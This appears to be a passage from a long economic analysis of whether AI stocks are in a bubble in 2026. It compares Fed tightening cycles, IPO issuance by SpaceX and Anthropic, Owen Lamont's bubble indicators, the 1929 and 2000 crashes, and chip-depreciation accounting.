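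Higher yields had not yet lowered the market as a whole. The S&P 500 closed at 7,316 on 29 July and 7,401 on 2 December, although the ten-year yield had risen by 0.4 percentage points. In the example with 5% growth, a permanent rise of that size in the required return would lower the price by about 12%. Higher profit forecasts probably offset much of the effect of higher yields.

### What happened when the Fed tightened before

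| Tightening | Fed rate | When shares peaked |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–29 | 3.5% to 6% (New York discount rate) | 19 months after the first rise |
| 1999–2000 | 4.75% to 6.5% | 8 months after the first rise (Nasdaq) |
| 2022–23 | near zero to 5.25–5.5% | 10 weeks before the first rise |

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York began raising its discount rate, the rate at which it lent to banks, in February 1928. Interest rates on loans for buying shares also rose, briefly reaching 20% in March 1929. Yet the Dow Jones index almost doubled between February 1928 and its peak in September 1929. The high rates attracted new lenders, including companies with spare cash, so speculators could keep borrowing while the Fed was trying to restrain them. The economy began to shrink in August 1929, before the crash. This supports Dalio's view that expensive credit can end a boom, but it took more than a year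 and a half.

In 1999 and 2000 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index also almost doubled after the Fed's first increase. It peaked in March 2000, when the Fed had made four of its six increases. The Fed cut rates quickly from January 2001, but the index kept falling until October 2002. If a shortage of cash had been the main problem, lower rates should have helped sooner. Even with cheaper loans, many internet companies never earned the profits that investors had priced into their shares.

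The 2022 decline in stocks is the clearest example of discounting. The S&P 500 lost about 25% between January and October as the yield on ten-year inflation-protected Treasuries rose from about −1% to more than 1.5%. There was no recession. Investors began selling before the Fed's first increase in March because they expected it. The Fed kept raising rates until July 2023, but by then shares had recovered much of the loss, and in January 2024 the index passed its old record. Higher rates had brought down high share prices without causing the chain of defaults and forced selling that Dalio describes.

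These three episodes are well known because shares fell. Between February 1994 and February 1995 the Fed doubled its rate from 3% to 6%, but the S&P 500 ended 1994 roughly where it had started, then more than tripled by March 2000. Central banks usually raise rates when the economy is strong, and shares tend to be expensive then, so anyone looking back from a crash is likely to find a rate rise. Counting from September 2026, the delays of 1929 and 2000 would put a peak between May 2027 and April 2028. That range is too wide to help an investor, even if the pattern were reliable.

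### Whether central banks can prick a bubble

The economist Jordi Galí argued in 2014 that raising rates could make a bubble grow. Suppose a share sells for $100 but its future dividends are worth only $80. The other $20 is a bubble that pays no income, so rational investors will hold it only if they expect it to grow as fast as money invested elsewhere. At an interest rate of 4%, it has to reach $20.80 in a year, and at 6% it has to reach $21.20. A rate rise therefore makes the bubble grow faster, although it also reduces the value of the future dividends.

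Galí and Luca Gambetti tested this on American data in 2015. They found long periods in which share prices dipped after an unexpected tightening and then kept rising. The result depends on their assumption that the Fed barely reacted to share prices in the short run. Galí's theory also assumes that investors calculate the return they need, which is a poor description of the people Dalio calls crapshooters. If those people buy because prices have been rising, the initial dip could drive them away. In the theory, a bubble can also shrink as soon as the central bank raises rates.

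Japan's experience shows that raising interest rates can bring down asset prices but also badly damage the economy. The Bank of Japan raised its discount rate from 2.5% in May 1989 to 6% in August 1990, partly to restrain share and land prices. The main share index peaked in December 1989 and lost more than 60% by August 1992. Banks had lent heavily against land, and the economy stagnated for years. Bernanke, who later chaired the Fed, said in a 2002 speech that the Fed had made a similar mistake in 1928 and 1929, when it weakened the wider economy by trying to stop speculation.

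Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied bubbles in shares and housing in 17 countries over 140 years in *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015). They found that bubbles did the most damage when credit had grown rapidly, and that housing bubbles financed by credit were particularly dangerous. Share bubbles with little borrowing behind them often did little harm. This evidence supports Dalio's concern about leverage, and it gives central banks a reason to act early when loans are growing along with prices. But it does not show that higher interest rates are the best tool, and they also raise costs for home buyers and small firms unconnected to AI. The Fed could instead limit borrowing against shares. It has been able to set minimum down payments for share purchases since 1934, though it has left the general requirement at 50% since 1974.

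### How exposed AI companies are

The biggest AI companies can afford higher rates. Most corporate bonds pay fixed interest, so a rise affects only new borrowing. If AI companies sold as many bonds as they did in 2025 at a rate one percentage point higher, they would pay about $2.4 billion more a year. That is small compared with the more than $1 trillion that the five largest cloud companies were spending over two years. Higher rates threaten their share prices more than their budgets, because investors are paying for profits many years away.

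Contractors that build data centres with borrowed money are much more vulnerable. A contractor that borrowed $800 million at 7% for a building that earns $100 million a year in rent after running costs would pay $56 million a year in interest and keep $44 million. If it had to replace the loan at 9%, it would pay $72 million and keep $28 million, over a third less. Private credit funds often lend at rates that move with the market, so some borrowers pay more within months of a rate rise.

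So far, worries about profits seem to have affected AI shares more than interest rates have. On 1 December, AI shares were recovering from what Choe (2026), in *Nvidia and other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover*, called a "brutal sell-off", even as worries about higher rates held back other shares. On 4 December, a weak jobs report brought the ten-year yield down to 5.01%, which should have helped fast-growing companies. But *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell by 8.1% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, by 12% in trading that day, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Two days of trading are too few to show what will end the boom, but the losses on 4 December came from the kind of disappointment that Dalio's theory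 treats as secondary.

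## Companies selling more shares as a trigger

Dalio said that bubbles are usually pricked by rising interest rates or by companies selling new shares. "There's almost nothing that's easier to produce than stock," he told Bartlett, as Lichtenberg quotes him. When houses or chips become expensive, builders and factories need years to make more, but a company can issue more shares with little more than its board's approval, some paperwork and a willing bank. So as investors pay more for AI shares, companies sell more of them, until there are more than buyers want at the going price.

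One example that fits this argument is the head of an AI company who was raising hundreds of millions of dollars before an expected downturn. In the transcript, Bartlett tells this story about a friend of his own, though Lichtenberg attributes it to Dalio. The friend was selling shares because he thought investors would pay less for them later, while the buyers were betting that the price would not fall.

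New shares can lower prices because someone has to buy them, even if nobody changes their mind about the company. This effect depends on how many shares reach the market. A sale can also signal that the people who know a company best think its price is high, and even a small sale may be enough to do that. Dalio's bubble gauge counts IPOs as a sign of investors' mood, while on the podcast he described issuance as a cause of the fall in prices.

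### The SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI listings

The first test came in June 2026, seven weeks before the podcast, with SpaceX's IPO. SpaceX sells rocket launches, satellite internet and AI models, and it planned to spend much of the money on AI. The IPO raised more than all the IPOs of 2024 and 2025 combined, according to Renaissance Capital's *SpaceX prices record-setting $75 billion IPO at $135, as expected* (2026). Anthropic followed in November with 980 million shares at $83 each. That came to slightly more than SpaceX's total, before counting any extra shares the banks could buy.

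| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Date of pricing | 11 June 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| IPO price | $135 | $83 |
| Value of shares sold | $75.0 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Valuation at the IPO price | $1.77 trillion | about $1.5 trillion |
| Part of the company sold | about 4% | about 5% |
| Rise on the first day | 19% | 17% |

The SpaceX figures come from Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026), Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About the SpaceX IPO* and SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk’s SpaceX pops 20%* (2026). For Anthropic, the price and number of shares come from Anthropic (2026), the valuation from Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), and the first-day rise from The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026). Anthropic's valuation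 is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those employees can claim.

Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share. Its valuation rose by more than half in six months, from $965 billion at its last private funding round in May. OpenAI has also filed for a listing, and some analysts expected it to be worth more than $1 trillion. By August, OpenAI's target date had slipped from late 2026 towards 2027, Lichtenberg reported.

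Insiders sold hardly any of these shares. SpaceX sold only new shares, so all the money went to the company, according to *SpaceX's $75B IPO Lock-Ups Complicate Insider Exit Narrative*. Anthropic's existing shareholders sold 2.4% of the shares on offer, worth about $2 billion. But insiders' restraint is weak evidence of what they thought of the price, because they usually have to sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after an IPO. Lock-ups usually last 180 days, and when they end a glut of shares often pushes the price down, according to Fortune (2026).

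Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, and some major investors agreed not to sell their shares for 366 days, until June 2027. Other early investors have a 180-day lock-up but can sell some shares sooner as the company reports its quarterly results, according to *Initial public offering of SpaceX*. The 180 days end around 8 December 2026.

SpaceX closed at about $161 on its first day, but by early August it had traded below the IPO price of $135, a loss of more than 16% for anyone who bought at that first close. The fall shows that the first day's buyers were too optimistic, at least for the summer. A flood of insiders' shares was not the reason, because lock-ups still prevented most insiders from selling.

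### Finding buyers for the new shares

A company that sells only 4% of its shares can charge a price that very few investors would pay. In a simple example, a company has 100 shares and 100 possible buyers who want one share each. The most optimistic would pay $100, the next $99, the next $98 and so on. If the company sells four shares, it can charge $97, because four people will pay that much. If insiders later sell another 21, the price has to fall to $76 to attract 25 buyers in total, a drop of more than a fifth without any bad news.

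Pessimists could in theory correct the first price by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. That is hard when few shares are available to borrow.

Capital Economics, a research firm, estimated that investors would have to absorb another $750 billion of shares if the tradable part of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI rose to 25%, according to interactive investor's *SpaceX IPO*. With Gabaix and Koijen's multiplier of 5, sales of that size would lower the value of American shares by about $3.75 trillion, or 5%. With a multiplier of 1, the fall would be 1%. Both figures assume that the owners all sell at once and put none of the money back into shares, so they are probably too high.

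Several experts thought the market could absorb the new shares. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, said in Goldman Sachs' *Is the Surge in US IPOs a Warning Sign for Investors?* (2026) that American companies had recently been paying shareholders about $600 billion a year in dividends and $1 trillion through buybacks, money that shareholders need to put somewhere. The Swiss bank UBS expected buybacks to continue at about $1.2 trillion a year. Its *Record equity issuance shouldn't be a headwind for equity markets* put 2026 issuance only slightly above the long-term average relative to the size of the market. Rebecca Patterson, once Bridgewater's chief investment strategist, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *SpaceX Goes Public + What IPOs Tell Us About Capital Markets* that buybacks were expected to offset almost all the new supply.

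The best-known evidence that the supply of shares affects their price comes from the dot-com years. In 2003 Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson studied what happened to about 400 internet companies when their lock-ups expired. On average the shares then did worse than their benchmark, by as much as 33% over the longer run. An unprecedented number of lock-ups ended in the first half of 2000, just as internet shares collapsed, and Ofek and Richardson linked the two. They argued that optimists had set prices while lock-ups kept insiders from selling and short sellers could find few shares to borrow, and that the expiries allowed people with lower opinions of the companies to sell.

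Lock-up expiries normally do much less damage. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka studied 1,948 expiries from 1988 to 1997 and found an average fall of 1.5% over three days. Even a fall that small is a puzzle for Fama's theory of efficient markets, because investors know the date months in advance and should already have allowed for it.

In 2008, Paul Schultz, another finance professor, disputed the idea that expiring lock-ups caused the dot-com crash. He found that internet shares fell heavily in the spring of 2000 whether or not their own lock-ups were expiring. If extra shares had caused the collapse, the companies whose lock-ups were expiring should have fallen most. Defenders of Ofek and Richardson could answer that investors treated internet shares as interchangeable, so extra shares in one company drew money away from all of them. That is possible, but it makes the theory much harder to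 test, since any fall in the sector would then be consistent with it.

### Owen Lamont's four conditions

The person most closely associated with issuance as a signal is Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor at the University of Chicago. He has a checklist of four conditions for a bubble, which he calls the "Four Horsemen of the Bubble Apocalypse". Lamont (2024), in *No we are not in a bubble yet*, gave a test for each:

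- **Overvaluation:** prices are unreasonably high by historical standards, and distinguished economists say so publicly.
- **Bubble beliefs:** unusually many investors think prices are too high but will keep rising. He wanted at least 65% of individual investors in a long-running Yale survey to call shares too expensive. The figure in March 2024 was 47%.
- **Issuance:** over the past year, companies have taken in more money from shareholders than they have paid out.
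- **New participants:** people or institutions that had not owned shares before are buying them.

Lamont gives issuance and overvaluation the most weight because they are the easiest to measure and to compare across decades. He also has a theory of issuance, which he illustrates in *Bubble Watch, Part 1* with a company that owns 100 carrots worth $1 each and has 100 shares, so each share is worth $1. Excited investors bid the share price up to $2. The company sells them 100 new shares for $200 and buys 200 more carrots. It now has 300 carrots and 200 shares, so each share is worth $1.50. When the excitement passes, the old shareholders have gained 50 cents a share and the new ones have lost 50 cents. A company run for its existing shareholders should therefore sell shares when they are overpriced and buy them back when they are cheap.

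Short sellers also profit from high prices, but they can lose everything if prices rise further before they fall. A company that sells new shares too early only misses out on a higher price, so Lamont trusts companies to act on high prices when other well-informed investors are too frightened to. His 2008 research with Andrea Frazzini found that when individuals put $10 billion into a group of companies' shares through mutual funds, those companies issued about $3 billion in new shares.

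| Condition | March 2024 | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation | faint signs | plausible | stronger, but not extreme |
| Bubble beliefs | absent | present | present |
| Issuance | absent | absent | present |
| New participants | absent | present | present |
| Verdict | "not even close" to a bubble | boom, not yet a bubble | 70% chance of a bubble |

Three of the conditions for a bubble were present in December 2025, but Lamont concluded in *We are Not in an AI Bubble* that there wasn't one, because companies were buying back more shares than they sold. He had said in Acadian Asset Management's *Bubble Watch, Part 4* that a huge wave of IPOs in 2026 would be a sign that the bubble had arrived. By June 2026, shortly before SpaceX listed, he wrote that "the season of chaos is at hand", according to Fortune (2026). In July he told Goldman Sachs that one enormous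 IPO did not amount to a wave. The estimate of a 70% chance that a bubble was already under way came in an email quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*.

Lamont deserves some credit for naming the missing evidence before it appeared. He could easily have found a fifth reason for calm once the fourth condition was met, but he didn't. He also told Lichtenberg what would make him certain, including a successful Anthropic IPO and a wave of smaller IPOs, perhaps five a week, as in 2021. Anthropic's shares rose 17% the day after the article appeared.

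His December 2025 sketch of a full-blown AI bubble was more extreme, with at least one IPO every business day, many shares doubling on their first day, $1 trillion of new shares from the Magnificent Seven, and a CAPE of 80. In 2026 the CAPE was about half that. First-day rises of 17% and 19% are within the 15% to 20% range that Lamont considers usual, and far below the 1999 average of about 70%.

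### Net issuance compared with 1999 and 2000

Lamont changed his mind because of net issuance, the value of new shares minus buybacks. In the year to November 2025, American companies bought back a net $69 billion. In the year to 12 November 2026, they issued a net $2.4 trillion, or 3.1% of the market's total value, according to Acadian Asset Management's *The smart money is selling equity*. That was below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021, but it did not yet include Anthropic, which Lamont expected to take the figure above its 2021 peak.

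SpaceX accounts for $2.2 trillion of the $2.4 trillion. Lamont's method counts a newly listed company at its full market value, although outside investors paid only $75 billion for SpaceX's new shares. The same treatment would add roughly $1.5 trillion for Anthropic and take net issuance to about 5% of the market. This is a defensible way to measure how much of the market consists of companies that have just chosen to list, but it greatly exaggerates how much money buyers have had to come up with. If SpaceX is counted at $75 billion, net issuance is $267 billion, about a third of 1% of the market, and Patterson's "almost a wash" was a good description of that.

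Comparing the 3.1% figure for November 2026 with 2000 also needs care, since Lamont's newer series seems to run about a percentage point higher than his older one, probably because he changed his data or method. In December 2025, he put net issuance at more than 5% of market value at the peak in 2000, above 2% in 2021, and −0.9% in November 2025. A year later, he put the 2021 peak above 3.1% and the November 2025 figure close to −0.1%. On the newer basis, the 2000 peak may have been nearer 6%, which would make the November 2026 figure about half of it.

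The stricter test he set in 2024, which counts dividends among the payments to shareholders, gives a less worrying result. Companies' net issuance of $267 billion was well below the roughly $600 billion they usually pay in dividends each year, so American shareholders as a group were still getting more money out of companies than they were putting in.

The technology giants had changed their behaviour the most. The Magnificent Seven went from $144 billion of net buybacks in the year to November 2024 to $276 billion of net issuance two years later. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta nearly $98 billion. Since the whole market's net issuance without SpaceX was $192 billion, the other companies must still have been buying back about $84 billion more than they sold. In 1999 issuance was much broader, with hundreds of IPOs, and all five of the largest American companies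 were increasing their number of shares, but it was also heaviest in the leading technology companies, including Microsoft and Cisco.

### Issuance and later returns

According to Fortune (2026), Capital Economics noted in June that total share sales, before subtracting buybacks, had surged in 1999, 2007 and 2021, and that a bear market (a long, steep fall in share prices) followed each time. Three cases are a small sample, and 2007 counts only if buybacks are ignored. Lamont's net figures were mostly negative between the dot-com crash and 2021 because companies were buying back so many shares.

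Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler carried out the standard long-run study in 2000. For each year from 1928 to 1997, they calculated the proportion of the money American companies raised that came from selling shares rather than borrowing. The stock market lost about 6% on average in the year after this proportion was in its top quarter, and gained about 14% in the year after it was in its bottom quarter. The pattern held in both halves of the period.

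A gap of 20 percentage points is very large for a forecast that anyone could have made from published figures, and critics suspected a statistical illusion. Suppose managers know nothing about the future and sell more shares whenever prices have risen. If the market climbs for three years and then crashes, most of the sales will come in the third year, and in hindsight the managers will seem to have foreseen the crash. Alexander Butler, Gustavo Grullon and James Weston argued in 2005 that this explained Baker and Wurgler's result. A year later Baker, Wurgler and Ryan Taliaferro replied with simulations in which the illusion was much too small to account for it.

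Ritter accepts that heavy issuance predicts low returns, but only weakly. He told Goldman Sachs that, like most indicators, it works "about 52% of the time". Lamont is more confident in the signal but warns that it can come years too early, as it did in Japan and in the 1990s. He thinks a wave of IPOs is more likely to mark the beginning of a bubble than its end. If he is right, issuance could be a good sign that AI shares are overpriced but would be a poor guide to when they will fall.

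The evidence is stronger for individual companies. Mark Bradshaw, Scott Richardson and Richard Sloan found in 2006 that companies that raised money did much worse in the following years, while those that bought back shares did modestly better. New listings also do badly on average over their first three years, but Ritter's data show that small companies account for this. Those with at least $100 million in yearly revenue have roughly matched the market after their first day of trading. SpaceX and Anthropic have far more revenue than that, so the average record of IPOs gives little reason to expect them to do badly.

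### When companies need the money

Companies also sell shares because they have good uses for the money, and AI companies have expensive projects. The rating agency S&P expected SpaceX to spend more cash than it brought in through 2029, according to Lichtenberg. A company like that cannot borrow everything it needs, because lenders want regular payments. It would have to sell shares even if it thought they were cheap. Banks did that in 2009, after the financial crisis, and Lamont himself uses them as an example of heavy issuance that had nothing to do with a bubble.

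Lamont accepts that AI companies have legitimate reasons to sell shares, but he argues that good projects have not protected shareholders in the past. British and American railway companies in the 1800s and internet companies in the 1990s raised huge sums for technologies that did change the world, but their investors were generally disappointed. The companies that gained most from the internet may not have been publicly traded during the boom, since Google and Netflix listed only after the crash.

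Baker and Wurgler's measure also partly answers the objection. A company that needs money can borrow or sell shares, so its choice gives some evidence about whether its shares are overpriced, even when the need is real. Until 2026 that evidence was against a bubble, since the technology giants were borrowing heavily while still buying back shares. Lamont took this as a sign that their shares were cheap compared with their bonds. Once companies sell both, he thinks investors may be overvaluing the whole business. But borrowing also became more expensive during 2026, which gives companies a reason to prefer selling shares whatever they think of the price. Asked in November whether companies were selling shares because the market was overpriced or because they had data centres to pay for, Lamont said, "I'm not sure. Could be both."

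Strategists at TD Securities pointed out that long-term interest rates could come under less pressure if companies pay for more of their AI spending by selling shares instead of borrowing. Dalio's account leaves out this possible offset and treats rising rates and share issuance as two forces pushing the same way.

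## How far the comparison with 1929 and 2000 holds

Dalio usually names 1929 and 2000 together, but the United States had its worst depression after the 1929 crash and only a short, mild recession after the 2000 crash. An AI crash could therefore hurt shareholders badly without putting many people out of work.

### The two crashes

The share of American homes with electricity rose from about a third in 1920 to about two-thirds in 1930. Over the same decade, the number of cars nearly tripled and two in five homes acquired a radio. The Dow Jones index of large companies rose sixfold between August 1921 and September 1929. Investors borrowed heavily to buy shares. By October 1929, loans to brokers, who lent the money to their customers, totaled about $8.5 billion, nearly a tenth of the value of all shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Many people also bought into investment trusts, funds that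 often borrowed to buy shares, including shares in each other. The Goldman Sachs Trading Corporation, one of the best known, sold shares to the public at $104 in 1928, and by 1932 they were worth less than $2.

The Dow fell 13% on 28 October 1929 and 12% the next day. It had lost almost half its value by mid-November, but regained about half of that loss by April 1930. Most of the losses came in a later decline that lasted until July 1932. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America, which were popular during the boom, lost about 98%, although the number of homes with a radio kept growing through the Depression.

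The Dow did not return to its 1929 peak until 1954, but investors recovered sooner because companies kept paying dividends and consumer prices fell by about a quarter. In 2009 the financial columnist Mark Hulbert calculated that an investor who reinvested the dividends had recovered the lost purchasing power by late 1936.

In the dot-com boom, the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about one in seven in 1995 to about half in 2000. The Nasdaq index rose nearly sevenfold in just over five years. Individual investors borrowed much less than in 1929, relative to the size of the market, but telecommunications companies borrowed heavily and laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. WorldCom, one of the largest of these companies, also hid costs through accounting fraud, and its bankruptcy in July 2002 was the biggest in American history up to then.

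| | 1929 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Boom's main index, peak to trough | Dow, down 89% | Nasdaq, down 78% |
| S&P 500 or its predecessor, peak to trough | down 86% | down 49% |
| Length of the fall | 34 months | 31 months |
| Main index back at its old peak | November 1954 | April 2015 |
| Fall in national output | about 26% | less than 1% |
| Unemployment | 3% to 25% | 4% to 6% |

### Whether the crash caused the Depression

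Dalio's example of a recession after a burst bubble was the Great Depression, but most economic historians think the 1929 crash was only a small part of the cause. In the best-known account, *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Federal Reserve. They argued that the amount of money in America fell by about a third between 1929 and 1933 because thousands of banks failed and the Fed did too little to replace the lost deposits. With less money to spend, people bought less, prices fell and debts became harder to repay.

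The timing supports them. During the crash, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent freely, and the city's banks took over about $1 billion of brokers' loans that other lenders were withdrawing. The first wave of bank failures came a year later, and many of the failed banks had lent to farmers, not to stock speculators. In October 1931, in the middle of the slump, the Fed raised its discount rate from 1.5% to 3.5% to stop gold from leaving the country.

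Ben Bernanke argued in 1983 that the bank failures also did harm beyond the loss of money. A local bank knows which of its customers are likely to repay, and when it closes, sound businesses can lose their only source of credit. Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs found in 1985 that countries that gave up the gold standard early recovered sooner, a pattern that a fall in American share prices cannot easily explain.

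Dalio's account fits the first year after the 1929 crash better. The economist Christina Romer argued in 1990 that the crash left people so unsure of their future incomes that they put off buying cars and other expensive goods. Sales of these goods fell sharply within months, while people kept buying food much as before. This is close to Dalio's story about restaurants, though in Romer's version people cut back because they were uncertain, and many had lost nothing in the market. Dalio could also reply that by a bursting bubble he also means defaults and the collapse of lending. But then his claim is about debt in general, and the share crash is only one of several things that might have set off the debt crisis.

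No depression followed the crashes of 1987 and 2000. In October 1987 the Dow lost 23% in one day, almost as much as in the two worst days of 1929 together, but no recession followed. In 2001 the economy shrank, mainly because businesses cut investment in equipment, but consumer spending kept growing and hardly any banks failed. The Fed cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within the year.

The recession of 2001 is therefore the better guide to what would happen if AI companies cut their spending and banks stayed sound. Fidelity reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta expected to spend about $700 billion on property and equipment in 2026, equal to roughly 2% of American output. Halving that spending would directly reduce output by up to 1%, though by less in practice, because some of the data centres are abroad and many of the chips are imported. A depression would require a further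 shock, such as data-centre loan losses large enough to bring down banks.

### Nvidia and Cisco

People who reject the comparison with 2000 usually point to profits. Dalio did so himself in February 2024, when he noted that Nvidia traded at 27 times the profits expected two years ahead, compared with 100 times for Cisco. Both profit forecasts can now be checked against actual profits.

Cisco's shares peaked at about $80 in March 2000. That was 100 times expected profits, which implies a forecast of about 80 cents a share. The company lost money in its 2001 financial year and earned 25 cents a share in 2002. Its shares fell by almost 90% and did not pass their old peak until December 2025. Yet Cisco was a successful business for most of that time, and by 2010 it earned nearly three times as much as in 2000.

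The forecast was too low for Nvidia. Its shares cost about $79 when Dalio wrote, adjusted for a later share split, so his ratio implied profits of about $2.90 a share in the financial year that ended in January 2026. Nvidia earned more than that in the first nine months of that year. Nvidia reported that it earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, with both figures roughly double those of a year earlier. That quarter's profit was more than twice what the company had earned in the whole year before Dalio's comparison.

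By April 2026 Nvidia's forward price-earnings ratio had dropped from the low 30s to about 20, according to Fortune (2026), because the share price had barely moved for three quarters while profits kept rising. Dalio's ratio uses profit forecasts for a year later, so it would have been lower still, perhaps a sixth of Cisco's, because analysts expected more growth. The gap between the two companies has widened since 2024, and the same is true, to a lesser extent, of the other leaders. Cresset Capital's *Market Update 6/30/26* (2026) put the Magnificent Seven at 27 to 31 times forward profits, about half the 52 to 66 times it gives for the seven largest shares of the dot-com era.

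The leading AI shares of 2026 were not priced like Cisco, but neither were the shares of 1929. In September 1929 the predecessor of the S&P 500 stood at about 19 times the profits its companies earned that year. The ratio was about 31 in March 2000 and, using analysts' forecast for full-year profits, about 21 in August 2026. By that measure 2026 looks much more like 1929 than like 2000, and buyers in 1929 could have told themselves that solid profits supported the price. Profits then fell by about three-quarters in three years. The Depression caused a large part of that fall, so it does not prove that profits were too high beforehand, but it does show that a moderate price-to-profit ratio gives little protection.

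Montgomery Investment Management makes this point with more recent crashes. The S&P 500's forward ratio was only about 15 before both the 1987 crash and the 2008 financial crisis. Profits were the weak point in the second case, because banks had been earning a great deal from lending that later went bad. The index's yearly profits fell from about $85 per unit in mid-2007 to about $7 in early 2009.

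### Berezin's earnings bubble

Peter Berezin of BCA Research argues that AI shares look reasonably priced only relative to profits, which he thinks are temporarily high. According to BCA's summary of his May 2026 report, this bubble will burst like all others, though the firm's indicators of demand for AI did not suggest that this was about to happen. In March, according to Fortune (2026), an economist named Higgins had similarly asked what would happen to the case against a bubble if the big technology companies' profits fell.

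In some industries, investors already price shares on the assumption that high profits will not last. Firstlinks notes that Micron, which makes memory chips, has at times traded at only three or four times its earnings. A ratio that low usually comes near the top of a cycle, when buyers expect profits to fall, so it does not necessarily mean the shares are a bargain. If a $40 share earns $10 in a shortage and $1 in the glut that follows, its ratio goes from 4 to 40 without any change in price. Firstlinks is fairly relaxed about the wider market, where prices had risen more slowly than expected profits, which is unusual in a speculative bubble. Berezin would reply that in an earnings bubble, expected profits do rise faster than prices.

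Part of his argument rests on accounting. When a cloud company buys chips, the chipmaker records the whole sale as revenue at once. The cloud company records the chips as an asset and spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, a yearly charge called depreciation. The purchase therefore raises the two companies' combined profits at first.

Suppose a chipmaker spends $25 to make every $100 of chips it sells, a gross margin of 75%, which is close to Nvidia's. A cloud company buys $100 of chips in the first year, $200 in the second and $400 in the third, then stops, and it writes off each purchase over five years. Suppose also that the cloud company's customers pay nothing to use the chips, which isolates the effect of the accounting.

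| Year | Spending on chips | Chipmaker's profit | Cloud company's depreciation | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $75 | $20 | $55 |
| 2 | $200 | $150 | $60 | $90 |
| 3 | $400 | $300 | $140 | $160 |
| 4 | $0 | $0 | $140 | −$140 |

For three years the two companies together report large and growing profits, although no customer has paid them anything. Losses begin in the fourth year and continue until the seventh. Over the whole period they lose $175, which is what the chips cost to make. An investor who owned both companies and looked only at their third-year profits would have been badly misled.

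Under normal accounting rules, suppliers record the revenue from equipping a data centre straight away, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years, which is reasonable because the data centre is useful for that long. Real customers do pay for AI services, and if they eventually pay enough, the suppliers' early profits will have been genuine. But AI spending has been growing fast enough for the timing to matter. In the year to March 2026, the four big cloud companies bought $434 billion of property and equipment but recorded only $149 billion of depreciation, according to Fidelity. The $285 billion difference equals about a tenth of what analysts expected the whole S&P 500 to earn in 2026. Not all of it is excess profit in the index, because buildings can last 40 years and some suppliers are foreign. But depreciation could rise by as much as 40% in 2027 even if the companies are right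 about how long their equipment will last.

The big four's reported profits may be overstated. Between 2020 and 2024 they repeatedly raised their estimates of how long their equipment would last. Writing off $100 billion of servers over six years instead of four cuts the yearly expense from $25 billion to under $17 billion, which adds more than $8 billion to yearly profits without bringing in any cash. Amazon shortened its estimate for some equipment in 2025 because AI was changing so quickly. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* reports that the hourly rent for Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2023, fell from nearly $8 in 2024 to less than $1 in early 2026. It estimates that a chip stops covering its full cost in the fourth year, though owners keep running it because the rent still exceeds the electricity bill.

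Berezin expects the largest cloud companies to hold about $2 trillion of AI assets by 2030, according to Sharecafe's *BCA Research Warns of Emerging AI Bubble*. If those assets last five years, depreciation will cost about $400 billion a year.

*There isn't just one AI bubble, strategist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Dhaval Joshi, who used to work with Berezin at BCA, prefers the term "profit margin bubble". Joshi worries about what will happen to chipmakers once the shortage ends. If a chip that costs $25 to make sells for $50 instead of $100, the profit on it drops from $75 to $25, and the maker has to sell three times as many to earn the same amount. That would be hard, but not impossible in an industry that doubles its sales in a year. Unlike most people on either side of the argument, Joshi has said what would change his mind, namely margins coming down to normal while profits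 held up.

Strategists at Bank of America think profits could either fall back or stay high, Goldstein reports in *Bank of America strategists see a different historical parallel*. Margins were also high early in the radio boom of the 1920s and the technology boom of the 1990s, when capacity was scarce, but they shrank once supply caught up and depreciation rose. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, however, American profits rose from 5–8% of national output to 10–12%, as companies gained access to cheaper labour. If AI lets companies replace a lot of paid work, profits could again settle at a higher level. The strategists were sceptical, because profit forecasts had run well ahead of measures of economic activity.

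### What customers pay for AI

Whether there is an earnings bubble depends mostly on how much end customers spend on AI. The annualized revenue of new AI companies rose from $5 billion to $47 billion in a year, according to Activant Capital, an investment firm with an interest in the boom. Cloud companies also told investors that they could not supply all the computing power their customers wanted. In the dot-com years, by contrast, much of the new fibre-optic cable lay unused.

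Still, $47 billion is small beside the spending. If the $700 billion that the big four planned to spend in 2026 buys things that last seven years on average, those purchases will add $100 billion to their yearly costs, before electricity and staff. The comparison is a little unfair to the cloud companies, which also use AI to sell more of their own advertising and software. But the new companies' revenue is not profit, and they pay a large part of it to the cloud companies for computing power, so adding the two groups' revenue together would count some of it twice.

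In October 2025 the economists Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Joe Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Ryan Cummings first argued that AI was in a bubble. Almost a year later, they concluded in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings 2026) that the gap between the industry's spending and its returns had widened, and that the revenue needed to close it looked implausibly large. They may be right, but most people would also have called a ninefold rise in a year implausible beforehand. The report in early December that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets is better evidence for their view, since OpenAI's promises to buy computing power depend on meeting those targets.

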